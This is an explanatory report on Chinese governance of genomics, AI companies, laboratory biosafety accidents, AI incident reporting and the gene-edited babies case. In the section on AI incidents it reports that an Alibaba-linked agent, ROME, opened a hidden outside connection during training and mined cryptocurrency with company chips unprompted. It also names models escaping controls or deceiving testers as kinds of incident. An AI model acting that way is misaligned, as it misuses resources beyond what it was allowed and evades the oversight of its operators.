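DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models but keep their training data private. BGI made a similar distinction when it published the findings from 141,431 women and kept control of their individual genomes. A model's weights reflect patterns in the training text, and outsiders can recover only fragments of the original. Companies attract users abroad by publishing weights, but releasing the data would help rivals and invite copyright claims. American companies that release weights usually keep their data private for the same reasons.

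Geneticists need approval for much of what they share with foreigners, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves. No Chinese rule made public by early December 2026 appears to forbid the release of model weights. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, but probably for commercial reasons. Officials could restrict releases without a new law by adding model weights to the list of technologies that need an export licence. In August 2020 the state added several AI technologies to that list, including text analysis and personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. The science ministry's rules on genetic data were 17 years old before it first punished anyone for sending the data abroad, so AI companies' current freedom to publish weights is only weak evidence that they will keep it.

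## What did the genomics money produce?

In February 2013, three years after the Illumina order, BGI was producing 10 to 20 percent of the world's DNA data, according to MIT Technology Review. It owned 156 sequencers and claimed to have sequenced about 50,000 human genomes, far more than any other group. Useful science and medicine took longer, and the profits did not last.

### How long BGI's lead lasted

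Some claims about BGI's size are much larger. *BGI's Gene Dreams* (Hu, 2018) credits the company with about half of the world's sequencing machines. That is hard to believe, because Illumina alone had sold 300 HiSeq X machines by the end of 2015. The 2013 estimate is more useful because it counts the data BGI produced.

BGI may not have had enough work for its machines even then. It did the sequencing for its study of the genetics of IQ almost for free, although the project would have cost $15 million to $20 million in the West. Robert Plomin, the London psychologist who supplied most of the DNA, said BGI had "all those machines and people that have to be fed". That is one collaborator's impression, but a company with enough paying customers would not usually do so much work for almost nothing.

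The machines also became outdated quickly. In 2014 Illumina began selling the HiSeq X Ten, a set of ten machines that could sequence about 18,000 human genomes a year. BGI's 128 older machines could have sequenced fewer than 12,000 at their launch speed of roughly eight days a run. Illumina later made the older model faster, but any rival with enough money could now buy capacity on BGI's scale in one order. Novogene did, and by 2017 it claimed to have overtaken BGI. By 2016, estimates of China's share of world capacity ranged from 20 to 30 percent, and BGI was only one of several large owners.

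A single T7+, MGI's newest large sequencer, can handle up to 35,000 genomes a year, according to the company's annual report summary (华大智造, *2025年年度报告摘要*, 2026). Sequencing capacity is therefore easy to buy and loses its value quickly.

Customers gained from cheaper sequencing. BGI charged as little as $3,000 for a human genome in 2013 and $600 by 2021. Illumina deserves most of the credit for the fall to $1,000, which it reached in 2014, before BGI had sold a sequencer of its own. BGI contributed later by competing with Illumina. Berkeley biologist Rasmus Nielsen told The Wire China that BGI could usually underbid Illumina and deliver data at least as good.

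### The science and the medicine

BGI established its scientific reputation in 2002, when it published the genome of a rice variety in *Science*. It sequenced the SARS virus in 2003, but Canadian scientists did so first because Chinese officials had held up BGI's requests. It later sequenced the first genome of an Asian person, as well as the genomes of the giant panda and a man who died in Greenland 4,000 years ago. It also found a mutation that helps Tibetans live at high altitude. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory lists a 2017 cover article in *Science* on building a synthetic yeast genome. Mao Mao, chief scientific officer of BGI Genomics, said in BioCentury's *China's rising genomics start-ups* that genomics suddenly ranked much higher than physics or chemistry among China's basic sciences.

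Much of this work was sequencing genomes for the first time, which suits an organisation with many machines. Working out what the genes do is harder, and the Tibetan study is one of the few on the list that did so. Eric Lander, who directed the Broad Institute, the largest academic sequencing centre in the United States, said that "absolute scale is much less important than what you do with it". He ran a rival centre, but BGI's record up to 2013 mostly supports him.

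BGI has since put more effort into inventing methods. BGI Group's list of its 2025 achievements includes tools for studying gene activity in single cells and across tissue slices, and Genos, an open-source AI model of the human genome. Other researchers' use of its tools is better evidence than the company's own list. By the end of 2025, scientists had published 283 papers using MGI's single-cell equipment, 13 of them in journals such as *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science*.

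In medicine, the clearest success is the prenatal test, which spared many women a womb-sampling procedure that carries a small risk of miscarriage. Covid testing was another success. In early 2020, BGI's team in Wuhan built a laboratory in five days that could run 10,000 tests a day, and BGI later offered tests and laboratories to more than 80 countries. BGI estimated that its early testing cut the spread in Wuhan by nearly half, but the company was judging its own work, and the city was under lockdown at the time.

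Progress has been slower on tailoring treatment to each patient's genome, the promise behind the 2016 precision medicine programme. A genome helps a doctor only when researchers have already linked its variants to a disease and a treatment. Making those links takes medical records and years of follow-up, which buying more sequencers does not provide.

### BGI Genomics' boom and losses

BGI Genomics made a profit of 350 million yuan on revenue of 1.7 billion in 2016. Government subsidies of 34 million made up about a tenth of that profit, so the company would have been profitable without them. It sold 40.1 million shares at 13.64 yuan each when it listed on 14 July 2017 (BGI 2017). The price then rose by the daily limit for 19 sessions in a row and reached 131.63 yuan by mid-August, about 150 times the previous year's profit per share. Zheng Wei, an analyst at TF Securities, told Hu that the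 price might be a bubble.

| Period | Revenue, billion yuan | Net profit, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.7 | 350 |
| 2020 | 8.4 | 2,090 |
| 2021 | 6.8 | 1,462 |
| 2022 | 7.1 | 803 |
| 2023 | 4.4 | 93 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | −903 |
| 2025 | 3.7 | −617 |
| January to September 2026 | 2.7 | 50 |

Covid testing tripled BGI Genomics' revenue in 2020, and in 2025, after the testing had ended, revenue was still about a third higher than in 2019. However, the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, fell from 60 percent in 2020 to 39 percent in 2024. Some of that fall reflects the loss of unusually profitable Covid work, but prices would also be expected to fall when many laboratories need work for their machines. The company earned about 4.4 billion yuan from 2020 to 2022 and lost about 1.4 billion from 2023 to 2025. The figures for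 2020 to 2024 come from Stock Analysis' *BGI Genomics Income Statement*, and those for 2025 from BGI Genomics' *2025 Annual Board of Directors Work Report*.

BGI Genomics's 2026 recovery is fragile. 中国经济网's *华大基因Q3营收降13% 前3季现金流为负总股本29%质押* (2026) reports that the company's profit for the first nine months was only 13 million yuan excluding one-off items, that its operations used more cash than they brought in, and that third-quarter revenue fell 13 percent. According to 金融界's *华大基因前三季度营收26.93亿元，归母净利润5027.97万元同比扭亏* (2026), lower selling prices squeezed the gross margin again, and the company cut its combined spending on sales, administration and research by about 13 percent.

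BGI Genomics set aside 95 million yuan for customers' unpaid bills in the first three quarters of 2026, almost twice its profit for the period, according to its filing *关于2026年前三季度计提信用减值损失、资产减值损失和核销资产的公告* (2026). It also scrapped 32 million yuan of production equipment that it no longer used, though that could be ordinary ageing.

On 23 May 2025 the shares traded at 53.94 yuan, four times the listing price but 59 percent below their August 2017 level. By September 2026 the controlling shareholders had pledged 71 percent of their holding as collateral, up from 51 percent at the end of 2022.

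### MGI's market share and its losses

MGI also benefited from the pandemic. Laboratory automation equipment, which hospitals bought for Covid testing, brought in 74 percent of its revenue in 2020 and 56 percent in 2021, according to Yicai Global. Sales of that equipment fell 83 percent in 2023. MGI lost 607 million yuan that year, 601 million in 2024 and 222 million in 2025.

Leading the Chinese market has not yet made MGI profitable, excluding one-off items. In 2025, its sequencers took 74 percent of the market in public tenders, but the company's total revenue fell by 8 percent. Its annual loss before one-off items shrank by about 293 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, but most of that improvement seems to come from cutting research spending, which fell by about 300 million yuan.

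MGI did better in the first nine months of 2026, when revenue rose 12 percent to 2.15 billion yuan and operations brought in 450 million yuan in cash, according to 华大智造's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). It still lost 187 million yuan and cut research spending by another 24 percent. It could afford several bad years because it held $722 million in cash in September 2023, enough for about six years at that year's rate of outflow.

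### Did the state want profits?

Supporters of the buildup could answer that the state wanted capacity and independence, so company finances are the wrong measure of success. CSET, a critic of Chinese industrial policy, comes close to this view, arguing that sequencing "is not a service that the market would deliver on this scale" because the returns are too low for private investors.

China could hardly have banned Illumina's sequencers in 2025 without MGI's machines, which is a good argument for backing MGI. A private investor might well have given up on the company, which was still losing money ten years after its first sequencer.

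The argument is weaker for sequencing services. BGI Genomics was profitable before the pandemic, with profits of about a fifth of revenue in 2016 and about a tenth in 2019. Private companies also rushed to buy the HiSeq X Ten in 2015 and 2016, and investors, if anything, supplied too much capacity. But the state's precision medicine programme promised better treatment as well as capacity, and the treatment results are limited for the sums announced.

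MGI's research cuts could also put China's independence in sequencing at risk, because MGI might not be able to keep up if the technology jumps ahead again as it did in 2014.

### Idle computing centres

Local governments in China also bought AI computing capacity early, on a much larger scale than in genomics. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers, many with government backing, had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Chinese news outlets cited in that article estimated that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many centres were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that the government planned a national network to sell the surplus. Both estimates rest on industry sources, but the plan to sell surplus capacity suggests that much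 of it was idle.

Many of the centres suited their customers poorly. Their owners had bought chips for training models, but after DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download, many smaller companies stopped training their own. Demand shifted towards running models for users, which works better near large cities than in remote provinces with cheap electricity. Some centres also mixed chips from different makers, which are hard to join into one large cluster. The rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000.

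BGI's 128 sequencers had a better start than many computing centres, because BGI knew how to use the machines it ordered. Property developers or local officials owned many of the centres and expected tenants to turn up.

Demand has since grown enormously. Chinese users and companies were processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to the National Data Administration. The large technology companies handle much of this in their own data centres, so the growth does not necessarily fill a half-empty data centre in Inner Mongolia. Moonshot still depends heavily on chips overseas, which suggests that China has a shortage of the best chips and a surplus of older or badly placed ones. Operators rarely publish how busy their machines are, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2025 surplus remains.

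### Too many models, then a price war

Companies crowded into AI models as they had into sequencing. In November 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that China had 238 large models, up from 79 in June, and called the duplication a huge waste of resources. Many of the models did differ little in design or training data, though Baidu sold one of them and stood to benefit from fewer competitors. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, but several services could run on the same underlying model.

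The price war came in May 2024. DeepSeek offered its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens, ByteDance charged 0.8 yuan, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two models free, all within about two weeks. Some companies dropped out of the race, including investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI, which gave up training the largest models in early 2025.

Prices may recover more easily in AI than in sequencing, because laboratories sell much the same genome sequence, while a company with a better model can charge more. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 percent in February 2026, when it released a stronger model.

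The AI companies are much further from profit than BGI Genomics was when it listed. Zhipu's prospectus shows revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and a loss of nearly 3 billion yuan, yet investors valued the company at about $95 billion in June 2026. Its revenue could grow far faster than BGI Genomics' did. But BGI Genomics also looked like a bet on an industry with almost unlimited room to grow, and its shares lost more than half their value in eight years.

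### How good the models are

Chinese AI companies produced respected research sooner than BGI did, and more people could use the results immediately. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, though they trail the leading American models by roughly four to ten months. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That was slightly more than American developers' share. Downloads are an imperfect measure because one company's automated systems can download the same model many times.

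DeepSeek's paper on R1 made the cover of *Nature* in September 2025. It explained how trial and error with automatic scoring could teach a model to reason, and researchers elsewhere quickly built on the method. DeepSeek gave other scientists a method and a working model, while BGI's early papers had mostly given them data.

The empty computing centres barely slowed these companies. DeepSeek trained its models on a cluster it and High-Flyer had built for themselves, and Alibaba and ByteDance had their own data centres. The local governments and investors who paid for the unused machines bear most of the cost.

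## How was laboratory safety managed?

An idle computing centre mostly costs its owners money, but an accident with a dangerous microbe can harm people who live near the laboratory. Two such accidents in China are well documented, one at a government virology institute in Beijing in 2004 and the other at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou in 2019. BGI had no part in either, and reading DNA is much safer than growing live viruses. But national ministries that regulate genomics also regulate these laboratories, so the accidents are reasonable evidence of how Chinese officials respond when fast-growing science goes wrong.

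### Biosafety, biosecurity and the four levels

Biosafety means preventing people from accidentally catching or releasing a microbe, while biosecurity means preventing anyone from stealing, losing or misusing one. A World Health Organization (WHO) resolution drafted in 2024 makes this distinction, but Chinese laws use one phrase, *shengwu anquan*, for both. English translations of those laws therefore switch between the two words.

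Laboratory containment has four levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely cause illness, and level 2 is for those that cause treatable diseases and do not spread easily. Level 3 laboratories control airflow to contain microbes that cause serious disease, such as the SARS virus. Level 4 is for the deadliest microbes, such as Ebola, and staff usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

### The SARS infections of 2004

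Less than a year after the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, the virus infected four researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. One of them, a graduate student, fell ill on 25 March 2004. She infected a nurse and her own mother, who died. The nurse infected three relatives and two patients on her ward (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*). There were 11 cases in all, including two researchers who had been ill in February and whose infections were found only during the investigation.

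The health ministry and WHO concluded that researchers had probably worked in an ordinary laboratory with virus they believed was dead, without properly checking that it was. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* reported that WHO could not fully exclude other explanations.

China told WHO about the outbreak on 22 April, four weeks after the student fell ill but only a day after the nurse's blood tested positive. Most of the delay seems to have come from doctors missing the disease. The institute was also at fault for not promptly reporting that its researchers were ill. Once officials knew, they acted quickly, closing the institute on 23 April and quarantining 862 people in Beijing and Anhui province. The outbreak ended within a month.

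Five officials lost their posts that July, including the director of the disease-control centre, who resigned. Jia (2004) reported on the science news site SciDev.Net that no head of a Chinese research institute had previously resigned or been fired over management failures.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on laboratory biosafety on 12 November 2004, and several of its articles correspond to earlier failures in Beijing. A national expert committee must approve any new method for working with highly dangerous microbes. A laboratory worker who falls ill must tell the doctor which microbes he has handled, and someone from the laboratory must go with him to the doctor.

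The regulation also gave a laboratory that leaked a highly dangerous microbe two hours to tell the county health department, which then had another two hours to tell the national ministry. The regulation set no deadline for telling the public. Violators faced warnings, dismissal, loss of permits or prosecution, but no fines.

### The Lanzhou leak

Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, an animal vaccine plant in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and live *Brucella* bacteria escaped in its exhaust. The bacteria cause brucellosis, which rarely kills but can bring months or years of fever and joint pain. The plant belonged to China Animal Husbandry, a state-owned company listed in Shanghai. More than 10,000 people lived within a kilometre of it.

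Residents began to feel ill around September. In November, students at a veterinary research institute less than 500 metres from the plant tested positive, and the institute announced the infections in early December. Officials did not name the plant as the source until 26 December, four months after the leak ended. They said then that about 200 people had tested positive and that the bacteria would leave the body within six months. By the end of February, more than 3,000 people had tested positive, but officials did not publish the results, according to AsiaNews' *A year later, China's 'quieter outbreak' makes a comeback* (2020).

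| Date | Official number infected |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | 203 |
| 15 September 2020 | 3,245 |
| 30 November 2020 | 10,528 |

The September figure came a day after the Chinese magazine Caixin published an investigation, according to its article *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020). The city then tested 70,000 people and found about 15 percent infected. Some of the increase therefore came from wider testing, but officials had known of thousands of positive tests for months. Many patients missed the period when treatment works best.

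Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) reports that the company at first covered up the leak. It later offered 80 million yuan in compensation, and the first 3,244 people to sign agreements got about 7,450 yuan each. The authorities had revoked the plant's licences to make the vaccines by January 2020, according to the Indian news site Scroll.in. The company's market value fell by 1.68 billion yuan in a single day after the September figures came out.

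The two-hour reporting rule had been in force for 15 years when the plant leaked, but it was written for laboratories rather than factories. Even if it had covered the plant, it would not have required anyone to tell residents.

### The Biosecurity Law

China's legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law in October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. According to the translation in China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), anyone setting up a laboratory for disease-causing microbes must register it or get approval, and individuals may not set one up. Experiments must take place at the right containment level. Work with the most dangerous microbes needs approval from provincial or national officials. The head of the institution and the director of the laboratory are responsible for safety. They must prepare an emergency plan, hold drills and report leaks.

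Article 52 applies these rules to factories that handle microbes, which closes the gap that Lanzhou exposed. The law also forbids concealing, delaying or falsifying a report of infectious disease, or telling someone else to do so.

The law's penalty chapter allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, or more if the illegal income is large, for research that the state prohibits. But the specific penalty for a laboratory that works with dangerous microbes at the wrong containment level is still a warning, with dismissals if an outbreak follows.

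The law also gives the central government more control over what the public learns. A group of ministries and military bodies releases information about major incidents, and local governments may announce only lesser ones. State secrets are not released. This could stop a city from playing down a leak, as Lanzhou did, but residents may have to wait for Beijing to tell them about one. The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) keeps this arrangement.

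Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022), in *Human Genome Editing After the “CRISPR Babies”*, call China's reforms "event-driven". They write that legislators proposed the Biosecurity Law in reaction to the gene-edited babies of November 2018 and that Covid-19 sped it up. But according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, the legislature's five-year plan, published two months before the scandal, already listed the law among bills that needed more study. The scandal and the pandemic probably made a low-priority bill urgent.

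Changes to the rules have been lighter in quieter years. A 2018 revision of the laboratory regulation abolished a separate certificate that level 3 and 4 laboratories had needed for dangerous work, though they still needed approval for the experiments themselves. The third and latest revision, in 2024, probably came in a decree that amended 21 regulations on subjects from medical devices to internet cafés. Xinhua's *China trims administrative rules to boost business environment, opening up* (2024) presents the decree as help for business. In July 2025 the National Health Commission's *Administrative Measures for the Approval of Laboratory Activities* (2025) set out who approves work with the most dangerous human microbes. The commission approves all such work in level 4 laboratories, as well as level 3 work with the top class of microbe.

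Inspections also cover ordinary laboratories. In November 2025 Shandong province's health commission told county officials how to inspect level 1 and 2 laboratories. Each laboratory gets at least five working days' notice. It fails if it still breaks one "key" rule, three "priority" rules or six ordinary ones after a chance to correct its faults. Having a controlled entrance is a key rule, but having a system for reporting accidents is an ordinary one, so a laboratory without such a system could still pass.

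### Building more laboratories

SARS and Covid-19 also led China to build high-level laboratories. Officials planned a biosafety level 4 laboratory in Wuhan after the 2003 SARS epidemic. Construction finished in January 2015, and the laboratory passed the health authorities' assessment in January 2018, according to Global Times' *China expedites establishment of higher-level labs* (2020). The project took about 15 years from plan to use, whereas Illumina planned to install BGI's 128 sequencers within a year. Safety approval alone took three years, so the state does not always put speed first.

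Sixth Tone reported that the science ministry planned five to seven level 4 laboratories by 2025 and a level 3 laboratory in every province. Scientific American's *China to Permit Lab Poised to Study World's Most Dangerous Pathogens* reported that Chinese microbiologists celebrated the plan, while some foreign scientists worried that pathogens could escape. According to Sixth Tone's *China Publishes Plan for Dealing With Future Pandemics*, the government again promised every province a level 3 laboratory in 2020, which suggests that some provinces still had none. Guangdong alone wanted up to 30 within five years.

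A Guangdong official defended that plan by telling reporters that the United States had close to 1,500 level 3 laboratories, the South China Morning Post reported. His figure is hard to check. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that no comprehensive list exists, so its researchers had to search for laboratories through published papers.

Funding for upkeep has been a weakness. Yuan Zhiming, who directed the Wuhan level 4 laboratory, wrote in 2019 that some of China's high-level laboratories lacked funds for routine but vital work and relied on part-time researchers to manage safety. His account is credible because it reflects badly on his own field. The national gene bank had similar trouble with running costs. The Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) still describes rapid expansion and long-term operation as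 a challenge for policymakers.

### What Covid-19 investigators asked for

In 2004, WHO experts helped to investigate the Beijing institute, and the joint investigation found it at fault. Whatever the origin of Covid-19, the investigators who requested information about it got much less access.

An international team that WHO sent to Wuhan in January 2021 asked for raw data on the 174 earliest known patients. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said that the Chinese side had provided only a summary. In March, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had found it difficult to get raw data. Liang Wannian, who was lead author of the 2006 paper that frankly described Beijing's laboratory failures, led the Chinese scientists. He replied that the visitors had seen the material in Wuhan but that Chinese law did not allow them to copy or photograph some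 of it.

That July, WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected it as arrogant towards science. In April 2025 the Chinese government said in a white paper that it had shared its information promptly and that the search for the virus's origin should move to other countries. Two months later, a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

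The Biosecurity Law's limits on releasing information can't explain the refusals of early 2021, because the law had not yet taken effect. A better explanation is probably that the political stakes were higher than in 2004. The 2004 outbreak infected 11 people, whereas in early 2021 the American government was publicly suggesting that a Chinese laboratory had caused a pandemic.

### Accidents in other countries

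Other countries have made similar mistakes. Liang and colleagues note that laboratory workers caught SARS in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003, though neither passed it on. In June 2014, scientists at the American CDC in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead to less secure laboratories, an error similar to the one in Beijing ten years earlier. The agency had to monitor dozens of staff, none of whom fell ill. It announced the accident within a week and published a report the next month, and the head of the laboratory resigned. A year later, the US Army discovered that one of its sites in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade.

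The closest match to Lanzhou is Pirbright, an English village where a research institute and a vaccine maker shared a site. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The British government named the site as the likely source within days. Safety inspectors published their findings in about five weeks, and no one was prosecuted.

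China therefore stands out for how long Lanzhou's residents waited to learn the cause and for how much of the truth came from a magazine, but not, at least on the public record, for having accidents. The American government publishes a yearly count of possible releases of its most tightly controlled microbes and toxins. The count is usually around 200, and most of these incidents harm nobody. China appears to publish no such count, so nobody outside government can compare the two countries' accident rates.

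China has been quicker to punish. Five officials lost their jobs over the Beijing infections, and the authorities shut down vaccine production at the Lanzhou plant. Punishment gives managers a reason to be careful but also a reason to hide mistakes nobody else has noticed, and these two cases cannot show which effect is stronger.

### What happens when an AI system causes an incident?

China appears to have no reporting rule for dangerous behaviour by an AI model, such as escaping its developer's controls, so companies have to work out whether an incident falls under rules written for something else.

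The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to promptly stop producing it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities, but they set no deadline in hours. The duty concerns what a chatbot tells the public, so it would not obviously cover a failure inside a laboratory.

Rules on cybersecurity incidents set much stricter deadlines. Since 1 November 2025, an ordinary company has had four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the CAC. If the incident is major, the provincial office has one more hour to tell the CAC in Beijing. The total of five hours is close to the four hours in the 2004 laboratory regulation. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to make their first report. A company must also send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

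These rules classify an incident as serious based on its effects, such as a leak of personal information on more than a million people. They would probably require a report if an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, shut down a hospital's network, but probably not if a model deceived its testers or helped someone plan an attack that never happened.

The cybersecurity rules improve on the laboratory regulation by allowing officials to be lenient with a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, which should weaken the incentive to hide incidents. But under both, information goes mainly to officials. Companies must generally tell people whose personal data has leaked, but no rule requires them to tell everyone else what an AI system did.

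No Chinese regulator appears to have published an investigation into an accident caused by a general-purpose AI model. In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing users' chats that was open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, but the public learned about it from Wiz. The incident is weak evidence of how well the four-hour rule works, because it was an ordinary security lapse and happened before the rule existed.

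Researchers linked to Alibaba have been more open. In a technical paper released at the end of December 2025, they reported that an agent called ROME, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either. The company's firewall flagged the activity. The paper's account of the incident attracted little notice until journalists covered it in March 2026.

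California, where several leading American developers are based, also keeps individual reports from the public. Since January 2026, its law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. California's deadline is much longer than China's, but the California law covers some dangerous behaviour by the models.

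An AI accident would also be harder for outsiders to uncover than the Lanzhou leak. Caixin could find thousands of patients, and hospitals could test their blood. But if an agent misbehaves inside a company's own data centre, the company may hold the only records.

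## What happened in the gene-edited babies case?

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, spent two years on a secret experiment in which he edited the DNA of human embryos and implanted some of them in women. Chinese guidelines forbade the experiment, and the public learned of it in November 2018 only because he wanted to publish it. Changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, called germline editing, is riskier than treating a patient's own cells because a child can pass the change on to descendants. The scandal led to most of China's current law on gene editing.

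### The scientist and his companies

He Jiankui first became known for sequencing. He earned a doctorate at Rice University in Texas, worked at Stanford, and returned to China in 2012 to join the Southern University of Science and Technology, which Shenzhen had just founded. He also started Direct Genomics, which developed a sequencer. In 2017 state television profiled him in a series on Chinese scientific achievements. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) quotes him telling viewers, "Somebody said we shocked the world with our machine."

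They report that he received generous support from central and local government and won a place in the Thousand Talents Plan. He was a major shareholder in seven companies, two of them in genetic testing. He hid these interests from the couples he recruited, and he declared no competing financial interests in a paper on the ethics of germline editing that the journal later retracted.

### The experiment and its ethical faults

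Starting in March 2017, He recruited eight couples through a volunteer group for people with HIV. In each couple, the man had the virus and the woman did not. The team used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. For Better Science (2018), a blog that covered the story as it broke, reported seven couples because one had dropped out.

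The couples did not need gene editing to have healthy children. Washing the father's sperm before fertilisation effectively prevents HIV transmission, and the team did this too. He Jiankui never told the couples that sperm washing was an alternative to gene editing, and the consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research.

Chinese rules also barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the experiment may have been these couples' only way to get it in China. The couples had strong reasons to accept whatever the researchers offered. The team evaded the rule by sending healthy people to take the blood tests.

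According to Chen and colleagues, the editing also failed to give either of the twins born in 2018 the exact change He Jiankui intended, and it altered other parts of their genomes. The procedure exposed the girls to unknown risks for little or no benefit.

### From the announcement to the prison sentence

He Jiankui had submitted a paper to *Nature*, which requires authors to register human trials in a public database. He registered the trial after the fact in a Chinese registry on 8 November 2018. MIT Technology Review found the documents and published the story on 25 November. He then announced the births on YouTube, when it was already 26 November in China.

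The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated the experiment as a "historical breakthrough", then deleted the article as criticism spread. The same day, more than 120 Chinese scientists signed an open letter that called the experiment crazy. On 28 November, He Jiankui defended his work at a summit in Hong Kong and revealed that another woman was in early pregnancy with an edited embryo. National officials ordered a halt to his research on 29 November, three days after the news reached China.

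Investigators from Guangdong province reported their findings on He Jiankui on 21 January 2019, and his university dismissed him. On 30 December a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence, because Chinese law had no offence that covered editing babies. It sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), and gave his colleagues lighter sentences. The court also confirmed that a third edited baby had been born.

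### Which safeguards failed?

The 2003 guidelines on embryo research clearly banned implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they were not legally binding. The legal scholars Wang and colleagues describe the sanctions as mild and the enforcement as lax. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) found that no law before 2018 dealt directly with germline editing. The relevant provisions were scattered across ministry rules that had not kept up with the technology.

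The next safeguard was ethics review. His registration listed approval from a private maternity hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital said it suspected forged signatures, and the official investigation concluded that he had forged the approval. Before that, the Associated Press had quoted an administrator who headed the hospital's ethics panel as saying the work was ethical. The public evidence does not establish how much the hospital knew.

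Even a genuine approval might not have protected anyone. Peng and colleagues note that researchers needed only the consent of their own institution's committee, which might lack the expertise to judge embryo editing. No regional or national body had to see the approval before the work began, so nobody outside the project was likely to notice a forgery.

He Jiankui's university said he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018 and had done the work elsewhere without telling it. But he began recruiting couples in March 2017, nearly a year before his leave began.

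Several foreign scientists also knew. Chen and colleagues describe a "circle of trust" of people, mostly abroad, whom He Jiankui told about his plans or results. Some objected in private, but none went public. The Associated Press reported in January 2019 that one of them, the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of a pregnancy in April 2018 and disapproved by email, but remained a scientific adviser to Direct Genomics for months afterwards.

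Chen and colleagues think these scientists shared some responsibility, because professional codes ask researchers to report misconduct and publicity eventually stopped the experiment. In the scientists' defence, they had learned about it in confidence and had no obvious authority abroad to tell. He Jiankui worked in Shenzhen under Chinese rules that most of them probably did not know. Even so, a report in spring 2018 could have prevented the third pregnancy.

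### A lone offender or a system that rewarded being first?

The Guangdong investigators blamed one man, finding that he had organised a secret team, deliberately evaded supervision and forged documents. The swapped blood tests and his own writing support this account. According to Chen and colleagues, he wrote just weeks before he began that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to edit embryos for reproduction without resolving the safety problems. Many Chinese scientists condemned him within hours. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, said that hundreds or thousands of scientists could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity to do it" (Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026)). Nobody else is known to have done so, which suggests that his character mattered.

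Chen and colleagues argue that the political and institutional environment also mattered. National plans had made biomedicine a strategic industry, and the government assessed universities partly on how well they turned research into products. Television and officials praised Chinese "world firsts". Many hospital ethics committees existed mainly on paper or gave in to pressure from above. The first reaction of the *People's Daily* suggests that He Jiankui had some reason to expect praise.

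The most disputed point is who funded the project. Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had raised the funds himself. But in February 2019 the health-news site STAT reported that project documents, including the trial registration, listed the science ministry, Shenzhen's science commission and his university as funders. He may have listed them without their knowledge or used a general grant for a purpose they had not approved. The documents do not prove that officials knew about the babies, but they make it harder to treat the project as separate from state-funded science.

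He Jiankui used deception to get past the safeguards that existed, but there were so few of them because of the system he worked in. The official account leaves out the system's role, which would have been awkward for the government to include because several of its own bodies had promoted him.

### What changed in law

China began tightening its rules almost immediately, but binding law took years. The broadest measure is the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), usually called Order 818, which covers new biomedical techniques.

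| In force | Rule | Main change | Time since the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Civil Code | Work on human genes and embryos must not endanger health or violate morality | 2 years 1 month |
| March 2021 | Criminal Law, Article 336 | Implanting an edited embryo is a crime | 2 years 3 months |
| February 2023 | Measures on ethics review of research involving humans | Universities and research institutes must review such research, as hospitals already had to | 4 years 3 months |
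| July 2024 | Ethical guideline on genome editing | No clinical research on germline editing | 5 years 7 months |
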